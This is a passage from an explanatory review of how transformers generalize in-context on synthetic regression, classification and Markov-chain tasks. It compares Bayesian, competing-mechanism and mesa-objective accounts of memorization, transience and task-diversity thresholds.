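log(1/p(w\*)) / T

plus a remainder that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, where T is the length of the prompt. A rare task thus takes more examples to infer, but the number grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If p(w\*) is zero, the expression is infinite, and a more general version of the theorem takes its place. That version compares w\* with a task that training does cover and adds a term for the mismatch between them. The mismatch typically grows in proportion to T, so dividing by T leaves a constant error, as in the two-task example.

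Both bounds favor training distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme tasks are rare but not vanishingly rare. Azizian and Hasan use Student's t-distribution, whose density far from the center falls as a power of w, while the normal density falls exponentially in w². In one dimension, with both distributions scaled to variance 1, the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has about 630 times the normal density at w = 5, which lowers the logarithm in the second bound from 13.4 to 7.0.

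Adding weight to the tails leaves less for ordinary tasks. The same t-distribution has about two thirds of the normal density at w = 1 and one half at w = 2, where many ordinary tasks lie. A heavy-tailed distribution also requires more training tasks. A few extreme tasks can dominate a small sample, so a network with low error on that sample may still do badly on new tasks from the same distribution.

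Azizian and Hasan checked these predictions on eight-dimensional regression with up to 64 examples. They trained networks on tasks from t-distributions with three, five or ten degrees of freedom and from a normal distribution, all with the same variance. They drew the test tasks from a normal distribution and moved its center away from zero in steps. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the network trained on normally distributed tasks did best for small shifts, and those trained on heavier tails did best for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. The design partly explains the result for small shifts, because the test distribution at a shift of zero is the same normal distribution used in training.

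Other results from the same experiments fit the view less well. For normally distributed training tasks, ridge regression gives the posterior mean, and it is accurate on remote tasks once it has enough examples. Given 64 examples with x = 1 and y = 5, it estimates w at 4.98. In Azizian and Hasan's tests, its error accordingly stayed the same at every shift, but the trained networks gained less from longer prompts as the shift grew. Azizian and Hasan attribute this to the low prior probability of remote tasks, but ridge regression assumes the same prior and still benefits from longer prompts on those tasks. Widening the normal distribution did not help the networks either, although it puts far more density on remote tasks. When Azizian and Hasan varied the variance, only the error on unshifted tasks changed.

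A likely explanation is that the networks approximate the posterior mean well only where training prompts were common, since errors elsewhere hardly raise the training loss. If so, some failures on remote tasks come from imperfect learning and would not occur with correct inference from the training distribution.

### Networks that beat the posterior mean

The main objection to this view is that some networks do better on new tasks than they would if they inferred correctly from their training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on more than about 64 tasks did better than dMMSE on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks. In their experiments, dMMSE is the unique posterior mean under the training distribution, so a network that consistently gives different answers is not inferring correctly from its list of tasks, even if its answers are more useful. Raventós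 and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian.

One defense of this view is that the network may be unable to store thousands of training vectors exactly, so it gives some weight to tasks near them. Raventós and colleagues tested this idea by replacing each training vector in dMMSE with a small normal distribution centered on it. They chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks, which favors the defense, but the network still did better than this smoothed version of dMMSE.

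A bolder reply is that the network does correct inference under a broader prior. Suppose that in the two-task example a predictor splits 99% of its prior weight equally between 1 and −1, and spreads the remaining 1% over the standard normal distribution. After four examples with y = 0.5, it still estimates w at 0.98. But if w = 1, the mismatch in every example must be noise, so the likelihood of w = 1 falls by the same factor with each example, whereas the normal distribution includes values near 0.5 that fit. The estimate falls to 0.85 after ten examples and 0.51 after twenty, so 1% of prior weight is enough to correct it if the prompt is long enough.

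Such a prior is not unreasonable, since a statistician who sees thousands of vectors scattered like draws from a normal distribution might well suspect that others exist. Raventós and colleagues also drew training vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Given enough tasks, the network came to match the best predictor for that distribution. The broader prior, if there is one, thus reflects the source of the training tasks rather than a built-in preference for ridge regression.

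Wurgaft and colleagues give the reply its most developed form. For them the useful question is under which assumptions a network counts as Bayesian. Their own account has two levels. Within a prompt, the memorizing and generalizing predictors each infer the task under their own priors. Over the course of training, a second inference assigns weights to the two predictors:

log (weight of memorizing / weight of generalizing) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

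N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the additional loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks. ΔC is the additional complexity of the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of the code and data needed to run it. γ and α are constants. Storing a long list of tasks takes a lot of space, so a learner with a prior preference for simple predictors may rationally favor ridge regression even though dMMSE has lower training loss.

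Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to the networks' outputs, and the formula then accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in their regression networks' predictions. This strongly supports the formula, but they tested it on prompts from the training tasks. They leave unfamiliar tasks, where the reply was needed, for future work.

### What the broader prior costs

The original claim was attractive because the experimenter could write down the prior from the training list alone, without looking at the network, and the list also determined dMMSE and all its errors. If the prior can be broader than the list, the same training data are compatible with both failure and success on a new task, so something else must determine the outcome. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, this is a preference for simple predictors, which comes from the architecture and the training procedure.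 The network's errors on new tasks are then no longer explained by its experience having given those tasks no weight, since that was also true in the cases where it succeeded.

The word "correct" also changes meaning. For dMMSE, it meant having the lowest expected loss on the training tasks. A network that approaches ridge regression has a higher loss on those tasks, so it is no longer optimal by the only standard used in training. One can call it optimal given a preference for simplicity, but the loss function contains no such preference.

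The view also risks becoming too easy to defend. If a theorist can choose the prior after seeing the learner's answers, many answers can pass for correct inference. The problem resembles the one nostalgebraist saw in defining "optimizer" too loosely. The danger is limited in regression experiments, because the experimenter knows which distribution the training vectors came from and can name the broader prior in advance, but nobody has that knowledge for a model trained on text.

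The reply can still be tested if the prior is determined first. In the two-task example, a predictor with 1% of its weight on the normal distribution gives 0.98 after four examples and 0.51 after twenty. Ridge regression already gives 0.47 after four, and dMMSE always gives 1. An experimenter could estimate a network's prior from its answers to short prompts and then check whether the same prior predicts its answers to long ones.

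## The view that several learned mechanisms compete

According to a third view, the network learns more than one way of predicting, and its answer to an unfamiliar prompt depends on which of them dominates at that stage of training. In explanations based on one objective or one prior, the network has only one way of predicting. The third view would explain why, when researchers test a network repeatedly during training, its behavior on new tasks can change even though the training tasks stay the same. For example, it may match ridge regression for thousands of steps and then drift toward dMMSE.

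The main evidence is transience, which means that a network loses, with further training, an ability to solve unseen tasks that it had earlier.

### Abilities that appear and then fade

Panwar and colleagues observed transience in the regression set-up of Raventós and colleagues. They trained networks on lists of between 2 and about a million tasks and tracked the error on new tasks throughout training. With 8 tasks or fewer, the networks never learned to solve new ones. With 16 to 64, they improved somewhat and kept the improvement. With 128 to 2,048, the error on new tasks fell until it equaled the error on training tasks, and the networks then agreed with ridge regression. Later the error rose, and by the end of training the networks' predictions were somewhere between those of ridge regression and dMMSE. With 4,096 tasks or more, the networks learned to solve new tasks and kept the ability.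 The rise in error was more severe when the vectors had more dimensions, and it still occurred when Panwar and colleagues changed the training settings.

The same thing happens in classification. In the 2022 experiment by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, networks learned to copy labels from the prompt for characters they had never seen, but training stopped after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps. They tested copying with prompts that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so the labels from training were no help. Accuracy on these prompts rose, then fell until the ability had disappeared, while recall of the labels from training slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed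 the decline.

This was surprising because the network could solve every training prompt by copying, so it never needed to recall a label. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often train small language models for much longer than usual, assuming that a model keeps an ability once it has acquired it.

They also looked for conditions that would preserve the ability. Deeper networks lost it about as fast as shallower ones. The number of characters mattered more than depth. With 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, accuracy peaked higher and declined more slowly than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each, although both sets held 256,000 drawings. Each character appears less often when there are more characters, which may slow the learning of its label. Making some characters much more common than others delayed both the rise and the decline, but with an extreme imbalance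 copying never emerged. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

### The detour through ridge regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined the regression case more closely in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 (2^15) tasks, and one more on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, so all the networks had one task in common on which the researchers could compare their answers.

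After 150,000 steps, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 were in between. Transience was clearest with 16 to 128 tasks, where the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. The error began to rise later when there were more training tasks, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Panwar and colleagues had found transience with larger numbers of tasks, but they used twelve layers instead of two and a different training schedule, so the range in which it occurs depends on more than the tasks.

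The error on new tasks doesn't show whether the networks also changed how they handled familiar ones, so Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts from the shared task at about 2,200 points during training. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which measurements vary most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although the analysis used neither formula. Networks with short lists moved straight toward dMMSE. As the lists got longer, the path bent further toward ridge regression before turning back, and with the longest lists it reached ridge regression and stayed there.

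This kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random movement, and the first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues therefore rely on the bend only because it coincides with the turn in the error on new tasks. Together, the two measurements show that the network's predictions on familiar prompts changed at the same time as its ability to solve new tasks.

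### Why the less accurate solution comes first

These networks end up near dMMSE because it has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. It is harder to explain why they approach ridge regression first. Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias toward simplicity, but that doesn't explain why the networks later move away from the simpler solution. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training.

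They take the trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes Bayesian inference about a model's weights. (The inference described earlier was about the task in a prompt, whereas this one is about which weights best explain the whole training set.) Let u be a solution, meaning a setting of the weights that minimizes the loss locally, and let U be a small region around it. After n training samples, the posterior probability of U is proportional to

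Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw, integrated over U

where ℓ(w) is the average loss with weights w and φ is the prior over weights. For large n,

−log Z(U) ≈ n ℓ(u) + λ(u) log n

The number λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution. In a model with a single weight, if the loss near the minimum rises as w², the integral shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss rises as w⁴, the minimum is flatter, the integral shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient works like a count of the parameters that a solution uses, and it is low when many small changes to the weights leave the predictions almost the same.

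Subtracting one such expression from another gives the log-odds between two solutions:

log [Z(ridge) / Z(dMMSE)] ≈ (λ_dMMSE − λ_ridge) log n − (ℓ_ridge − ℓ_dMMSE) n

Suppose that the loss of ridge regression is 0.01 higher and the coefficient of dMMSE is 20 higher. The log-odds in favor of ridge regression are then 128 at n = 1,000 and 84 at n = 10,000, but they fall below zero just before n = 20,000. The complexity term dominates early, and the loss term overtakes it because n grows faster than log n. With more training tasks, the losses of the two predictors become more similar, and dMMSE has more vectors to store. If the difference in loss halves and the difference in complexity doubles, the switch to dMMSE comes at about n = 91,000.

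This would explain all three patterns. With very few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network learns it directly. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the network learns ridge regression first and then switches to dMMSE. With many tasks, the switch comes so late that nobody observes it.

To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient for their trained networks. They moved the weights randomly near their final values, favoring low loss, and measured the average rise in loss. A large rise means a high coefficient. For networks that ended up near dMMSE, the estimate increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at around the number where transience begins. The difference in loss between the two formulas shrank, as expected.

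Beyond 32 tasks, however, the estimated complexity stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly implement dMMSE. So over most of the range in which transience occurs, only the shrinking difference in loss supports the explanation for the later turning points. Estimates made during training were also mixed. With some of the shorter intermediate task lists, complexity jumped at about the time the network began to move away from ridge regression. With longer lists, the jump was small or absent, possibly because complexity was falling in all the networks at that stage.

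Another difficulty is that the log-odds eventually favor dMMSE for any finite list of tasks, yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and the network losing its ability to change. They also acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula may only roughly describe how training proceeds.

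A preference for simplicity may not be needed to explain why in-context learning is transient in classification. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model with a gate that chooses between a predictor that copies from the prompt and one that recalls from the weights. As Carroll and colleagues summarize the argument, copying is at first more accurate for characters the network has rarely seen. Once the network has seen enough examples of a character, recall becomes more accurate because copying has limitations of its own, and the balance shifts toward recall.

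### A formula for the balance

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off into numerical predictions. In their model, the network's output is a weighted average:

prediction = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

log (p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is again the amount of training, ΔL the extra loss of the generalizing predictor and ΔC the extra complexity of the memorizing one. An ideal learner would gain the same amount of evidence from every sample, and the first term would then be proportional to N. But the loss of a real network usually falls along a power law, with smaller and smaller gains. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace N with γN^(1−α), where α sets how quickly the gains diminish and γ sets their overall scale. The third fitted parameter, β, is part of the complexity term:

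ΔC = (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) log 2

C_mem and C_gen are the compressed sizes of the two predictors in bits. A predictor's size as a computer program may overstate or understate how hard it is for a transformer to implement, and β adjusts for this.

They tested the formula on regression, on the simplified classification task described earlier, and on a problem with balls and urns. Each urn contains balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network receives a series of draws, with each ball put back afterwards, and must predict the probability of each type on the next draw. The memorizing predictor averages the proportions in the training urns, weighting each urn by how likely it was to produce the series. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count and converts the counts to proportions. If red and blue are the only types and a series contains six red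 balls and two blue ones, it gives red a probability of 7/10, whatever urns occurred in training.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison in 72 configurations with different prompt lengths, dimensions and network widths. In each, they trained networks at 11 levels of task diversity. They fitted the formula's three parameters to 80% of the combinations of diversity and training time and kept the rest for testing. The formula closely matched the regression networks. Its agreement with the classification networks averaged 0.92, and its rank correlation with the urn networks averaged 0.97, where 1 is perfect for both measures. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

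In three of the classification conditions, the networks memorized short lists more readily than the compressed sizes implied, so Wurgaft and colleagues adjusted the formula by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. The adjustment worked reasonably well, but the need for it shows that compressed size is an imperfect guide to what is simple for a transformer.

The formula also predicts when transience occurs. The two predictors have equal weight when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

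N\* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Since α is between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would quadruple N\*. More tasks increase ΔC and reduce ΔL, so the time to transience should grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn problem, although the last two transitions did not happen at the predicted times. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, and for 10 million steps to look for the transition with 512.

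This is one possible answer to the question Carroll and colleagues left open. A network that appears to have settled on ridge regression may be in a transition too slow to notice. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors during training, but the memorizing one faster. We don't know whether such a network would ever complete the transition. If the two predictors are nearly identical on the training tasks, ΔL is close to zero and N\* can become arbitrarily large.

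Evidence that a network contains two separate mechanisms has to come from inside the network, because even an excellent fit to its outputs can't establish this. Panwar and colleagues' networks matched a blend of two predictions, but a single calculation could produce that blend, and the same might be true here.

### Circuits behind the predictions

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for such evidence in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it, and a table called the transition matrix lists these probabilities. The researchers drew a fixed set of transition matrices for ten-state chains and trained the network to predict the next state in sequences, each generated from one of these matrices.

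Such a sequence contains two kinds of evidence, the frequencies of single states and the frequencies of adjacent pairs. A network can use either kind to predict the next state directly, which works for any chain, or to identify which training chain produced the sequence. The four combinations correspond to four phases of training. All networks began by predicting from the frequencies of single states. With few training chains, they went on to identify the chain, first from single states and then increasingly from pairs. With more chains, they switched abruptly to estimating the transition probabilities from pairs, which allowed them to predict new chains well. With an intermediate number of chains, this ability was again temporary, and the networks later turned to identifying the training chains. Identification has the lower training loss because recognizing a known chain takes fewer observations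 than estimating its whole transition matrix.

To find the circuits responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The circuit that generalizes to new chains was an induction head, a mechanism already known from language models. Its first attention layer attaches to each state a copy of the state before it. The second attends to positions whose attached copy matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A B C A B D A, the current state is A, and B followed both earlier occurrences of A, so the circuit predicts B without needing any information about the training chains.

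The memorizing circuit works differently. It encodes each adjacent pair of states as a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence and decodes the average together with the current state:

φ = average of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The encoder λ and the decoder ψ both rely on the network's feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Gibson and colleagues replaced the average φ from a sequence of chain A with one from chain B. Although the input still came from A, the network then predicted the next state with B's transition matrix. Simple linear readouts indicated that φ encodes how probable each training chain is, rather than the transition frequencies.

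At least in this setting, there are several mechanisms inside the network, not only several patterns in its outputs. But the two types of circuit don't correspond neatly to memorizing and generalizing. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal network with only the encoder, the average and the decoder. It could also generalize, provided that it trained on enough chains and φ could hold about a hundred numbers, one for each entry of the transition matrix. With few chains, it memorized even when φ was that large. Finding this circuit in a network therefore isn't enough to predict how the network will handle a new task.

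### Two boundaries with different causes

Gibson and colleagues found that two boundaries divide the phases. They call the first K1\*, which lay at about 94 chains. Below it, the network goes straight from its initial strategy to memorizing and never forms an induction head. They attribute this boundary to a race between circuits. Suppose the output is a mixture,

prediction = θ × (circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (circuit b)

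Training increases θ whenever circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b. The updates to circuit a's weights are proportional to θ, and those to circuit b's are proportional to 1 − θ. So the circuit that improves first gets larger updates, and the other nearly stops learning, even if it would eventually have been more accurate. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. The two are equally fast at about 94 chains.

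Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing the architecture or the data, roughly doubled K1\*. Giving the decoder the identity of the current chain sped up memorization and raised K1\* about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues also trained 64 networks with different random starting weights on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and others did not form one within 50,000 steps. At this boundary, a network's ability to predict new chains depended on chance as well as on its training tasks.

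The second boundary, K2\*, is the number of chains above which the network should keep its ability to generalize however long it trains. No experiment can observe this directly, so Gibson and colleagues measured how long the ability lasted with fewer chains. This duration grew roughly as 1/(K2\* − K)², where K is the number of chains, and the fit put K2\* at about 7,000. By this formula, the ability would last nine times as long with 6,000 chains as with 4,000. A second estimate, from the share of chains that the networks memorized, was about 5,000.

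Gibson and colleagues suggest that limited capacity sets this boundary. In their minimal network, removing one decoder layer lowered the boundary by a factor of ten, while adding an encoder layer made little difference. Wurgaft and colleagues explain lasting generalization differently. In their account, the transition only takes longer and longer unless the two predictors coincide. The measured times alone can hardly distinguish a delay that becomes infinite at 7,000 chains from one that merely grows very fast, but the effect of the decoder favors a real limit, at least for networks of this size.

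### Mechanisms that share parts

Competing mechanisms can overlap rather than form complete, separate circuits. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, returned to the classification of handwritten characters with a network of two attention layers. The prompt contained only two labeled drawings, one of which showed the query's character. After copying had faded, the network combined recall with use of the prompt. It chose the label that had belonged to the query's character in training, but it needed that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The network was right 98.7% of the time when the label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, and did little better than chance when the label was missing.

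In their most revealing test, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of the two characters in the prompt. A network that copies from the prompt gives the new label, while one that relies on its training gives the old one. A network that always gives the old label scores 0%, while guessing would score 50%, so the test can distinguish competently doing the old task from failing to understand the prompt. Early in training, the network mostly copied. Later the two strategies were about equally strong, and by the end accuracy had fallen to zero.

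Singh and colleagues then swapped layers between versions of the network from different stages of training. When they gave earlier versions the final second layer, behavior hardly changed at any point after the initial phase. When they kept the first layer from a given stage, behavior stayed as it was at that stage, even with a second layer from later in training. The shift from copying to recall thus took place almost entirely in the first layer, which at first connected each drawing with the label next to it and later stopped doing so. The second layer picked out a label and passed it to the output both before and after the shift.

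They also found that copying could not emerge quickly on its own and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it. They call this relationship "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. The number of layers each strategy needs also complicates the explanation based on simplicity. A network with a single layer can learn the final strategy, whereas copying normally takes two. By that measure copying is the more complex strategy, although it does not need to store 12,800 labels.

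Copying became permanent when the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the query instead of another drawing of the same character. A likely reason is that copying normally requires the network to recognize two different drawings as the same character, which can lead to mistakes that recall can avoid. With identical drawings, recall loses that advantage. This fits the idea that a strategy fades when another one achieves a lower loss.

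### Whether competition rules out an inner objective

Transience does rule out one simple version of the view that a network pursues an objective of its own, in which the network has a single objective from early in training onward. Such a network's behavior on new tasks should not first approach ridge regression and then dMMSE. A defender of that view would expect the rising error in the second half, since further training should entrench the restricted objective. The falling error in the first half is harder to explain, since the network got better at new tasks while training only on old ones. The defender would have to add that the network first acquired the intended objective and later replaced it.

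Nothing in the experiments excludes this. At any one stage of training, even a mixture of mechanisms can have a well-defined objective. Let m and g be the memorizing and generalizing predictions for a prompt and p the weight of the first. The average pm + (1 − p)g is exactly the value of a that minimizes

p(a − m)² + (1 − p)(a − g)²

At each stage of training, the network's answers are therefore optimal under some objective, and only the weight p changes between stages. But an objective of this kind is too easy to assign, as nostalgebraist argued about calling a one-layer network an optimizer. Under the 2019 definition, the network would have to represent the objective and search for outputs that score well on it. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced don't appear to do that. The induction head averages the states that followed earlier matches and the memorizing circuit decodes a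 vector, but neither generates and compares candidate predictions.

A defender can point out that the evidence for gradient descent inside transformers comes from other problems, mainly regression. Carroll and colleagues leave the internal analysis of their regression networks to future work. Such a network might contain one procedure that fits any vector to the examples and another that fits only vectors on the list. Training might gradually shift control from the first to the second. The competing mechanisms would then have different objectives, and a test for a divergent objective would be valid only for the stage of training at which someone ran it.

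### Whether competition is inference by another name

Someone who explains the network's behavior by correct inference can reply more directly that Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both describe the competition itself in Bayesian terms. On this view, training gradually shifts belief from a simple solution to an accurate one, and a transformer carries out this inference through the mechanisms.

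Gibson and colleagues' interventions show a limit of this reply. Slowing down the induction head doubled K1\*, even though it changed neither the training data nor the set of solutions available to the network. A Bayesian learner's conclusions depend on its prior and its evidence, not on how fast one of its circuits learns. A defender of the reply could still say that inference explains where training ends up, because networks on both sides of K1\* eventually memorize if the number of chains is below K2\*. The speed of the circuits would then explain which abilities appear along the way. That second explanation may matter more for predicting how a particular network will handle a new task, since networks aren't trained indefinitely.

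The two views also make different predictions about what happens within a single prompt. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weight p depends on the number of training tasks and the amount of training, but not on the examples in the prompt. A learner with a broad prior would adjust the weight as examples arrive. In the earlier case, the training list is 1 and −1, and every example is x = 1, y = 0.5. After twenty examples, a predictor that puts 1% of its prior weight on the normal distribution estimates w at 0.51, while a network that always gives 99% of the weight to dMMSE and 1% to ridge regression estimates it at 0.995.

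Wurgaft and colleagues' tests can't show which of these a trained network does, because their prompts came from training tasks, which give no reason to lower the memorizing predictor's weight. Long prompts from new tasks could help distinguish them. An estimate that stayed near 1 would favor a fixed mixture of mechanisms, while one that moved to 0.5 would favor inference under a broad prior. A move to 0.5 would not exclude separate circuits, though, since a network could learn to shift control between them according to the prompt.

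## What changes when the training tasks become more varied

A network trained on a fixed list of tasks can fall short of two standards. One is minimizing the training loss, which dMMSE does. The other is solving any task from the wider distribution, as the experimenter intended, and ridge regression does this best. With a finite list, the two formulas give different answers to the same prompts, so no network can fully meet both standards. Which one a network falls short of depends largely on how varied its training tasks were.

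### Where the threshold lies

In the standard eight-dimensional case, Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on lists of up to about a million task vectors. Each network saw 128 million prompts, so a longer list meant fewer prompts per task. With 32,768 tasks, each task had about 3,900 prompts.

The networks began to shift from dMMSE toward ridge regression at about 64 (2^6) tasks. To test whether the networks with longer lists had simply not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues kept each list fixed and doubled the number of prompts, then doubled it again. One would expect more data to make every network more like dMMSE, which has the lowest training loss. It did so with lists of up to about 16,384 (2^14) tasks, but with 32,768 (2^15) or more, it moved the networks closer to ridge regression on both new and familiar tasks. The task-diversity threshold is the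 list length at which the effect of more data changes direction.

The researchers first added data by enlarging the batches, the groups of prompts processed in each training step. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold. When they changed both batch size and the number of steps but kept the total number of prompts constant, the networks behaved the same.

The threshold is far higher than the figure of 64. A network trained on 1,024 tasks does better than dMMSE on new tasks, but 1,024 is still far below the threshold, so more training on the same tasks would make the network worse at new ones. Raventós and colleagues also tested networks on tasks halfway between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 training tasks, the network did as poorly on these as dMMSE. With 1,024, its performance was between that of dMMSE and ridge regression, and with 32,768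 it did as well as ridge regression.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold rose only slowly with the dimension of the problem. With a larger network, Raventós and colleagues found it at roughly 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions, 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. Covering the space of tasks would take far more. Even one vector for each combination of positive and negative coordinates requires 256 vectors in 8 dimensions and 4.3 billion in 32. The networks therefore can't be solving new tasks by finding a similar one among the training tasks. With about a million tasks, dMMSE departed further from ridge regression as the dimension grew, while the networks stayed about equally close to it.

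Smaller networks had lower thresholds. A four-layer network with narrower layers had a threshold of about 2,900 (2^11.5) tasks, compared with about 23,000 for the standard network. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the standard network made no visible difference. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found more memorization in networks with wider feedforward layers. Limited storage could explain why small networks stop memorizing at a smaller number of tasks, but it doesn't easily explain why extra width stopped mattering. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold, though networks above the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely.

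Another possible explanation is that the networks store the training tasks imprecisely, which the smoothed version of dMMSE was meant to test. With 8,192 (2^13) or more tasks, the networks beat that estimator, so near the threshold they do something better than recalling an imprecise list. Between 64 and 8,192 tasks, the comparison doesn't rule out imprecise storage.

### The reversal

Well below the threshold, a network nearly reaches the lowest possible training loss but fails at the tasks the experimenter cares about. Above the threshold, it solves those tasks but has a higher training loss than dMMSE would.

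Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and that the prompt has four examples with x = 1. If the true task is w = 1, the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.0001 for dMMSE and 0.059 for ridge regression. If the true task is w = 0.5, which is not on the list, the errors are 0.27 and 0.056. A network that used ridge regression would do better on tasks that never occur in training, but it would lose accuracy on every training prompt.

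This loss of accuracy remains at the threshold, even though the two formulas become more alike as the list grows. After fifteen examples in the standard case, ridge regression still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.17 in each of the eight directions. A region that small contains less than a millionth of the normal distribution, so a list of 32,768 vectors will rarely have a second candidate in it. By then, a network that had memorized the list could usually identify the exact vector, an advantage that the networks above the threshold lack.

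How much worse a learner gets on its training tasks as they become more varied also depends on the type of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that adapts its internal features during training with a kernel learner, whose features are fixed. As the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192, the kernel learner improved on unseen tasks but got worse on the training tasks. For the learner with adaptable features, the main effect was the improvement on unseen tasks. The total number of prompts stayed at 1.2 million, so the learners also saw fewer prompts per task as the number of tasks rose.

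### How the three views account for it

The view that the network pursues its own objective fits the networks below the threshold well. Above the threshold, fitting only the listed vectors would still give a lower loss, yet more training moves the network away from that restricted objective. A defender of the view can say that these networks acquired the unrestricted objective of fitting any vector. In that case, the objective that departs from the training loss is the one the experimenter wanted, and the defender can no longer assume that training entrenches whichever objective has the lowest loss.

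Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an inner gap, between the base objective and the mesa-objective, from an outer gap, between what the designers want and the base objective. If the base objective is the loss on the listed tasks, a network that matches dMMSE has no inner gap. It fails on new tasks because the list did not represent what the experimenter wanted. Above the threshold there may be an inner gap, but one the experimenter would welcome. If the base objective is instead squared error on any prompt, the classification changes, and the network that matches dMMSE is the one that satisfies the objective in training but violates it elsewhere.

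Below the threshold, the network behaves exactly as it would if it simply inferred correctly from its training tasks. Above the threshold, defenders of this view need the broader prior discussed earlier, and the effect of additional data makes even that reply harder to defend. A statistician who has seen 128 million prompts, all from the same 32,768 tasks, has overwhelming evidence that the list is complete. Another 128 million prompts without a new task should strengthen that belief, but the networks behaved less as if the list were complete. Defenders would have to argue that some limit on what the network can learn or store keeps it from using the evidence.

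Competition between mechanisms more easily explains why a network departs from dMMSE, since memorizing a long list takes longer than learning a general method. While the general method is still improving, more data can bring the network closer to ridge regression. But the memorizing mechanism has the lower loss, so it should eventually take over unless the network can't implement it. Researchers disagree about whether it does take over.

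### A boundary or a delay

Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long, for two million steps and about a billion prompts, to see whether a different solution would take over later in training. The threshold did not move. Below it, the distance to ridge regression fell and then rose, while above it the distance fell throughout, much as in a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

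Raventós and colleagues also measured when the distance started to rise. Up to 1,024 tasks, the time before the rise grew in proportion to about M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, the distance for a network trained on 4,096 tasks should have started to rise after about twice as long as for one trained on 1,024, but it did not rise during the run. They conclude that the learning dynamics differ on the two sides of the threshold. They acknowledge that every run was finite and had a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. A network barely changes in the last steps of such a run, so the distance has little opportunity to start rising then.

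Averaging the weights of two trained networks gave further evidence. When one had trained on a short list of tasks and the other on unlimited tasks, the averaged network had a much higher training loss than either. Once the list reached about 8,192 tasks, averaging raised the loss very little. The two networks had apparently found much the same solution, though this result describes them only at the end of training.

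Wurgaft and colleagues say the claim of a lasting boundary has been refuted. They point to the regression networks mentioned earlier, trained on 256 and 512 tasks, which still solved new tasks after 100,000 steps but were approaching the memorizing predictor faster. They expect such networks to eventually switch to memorizing.

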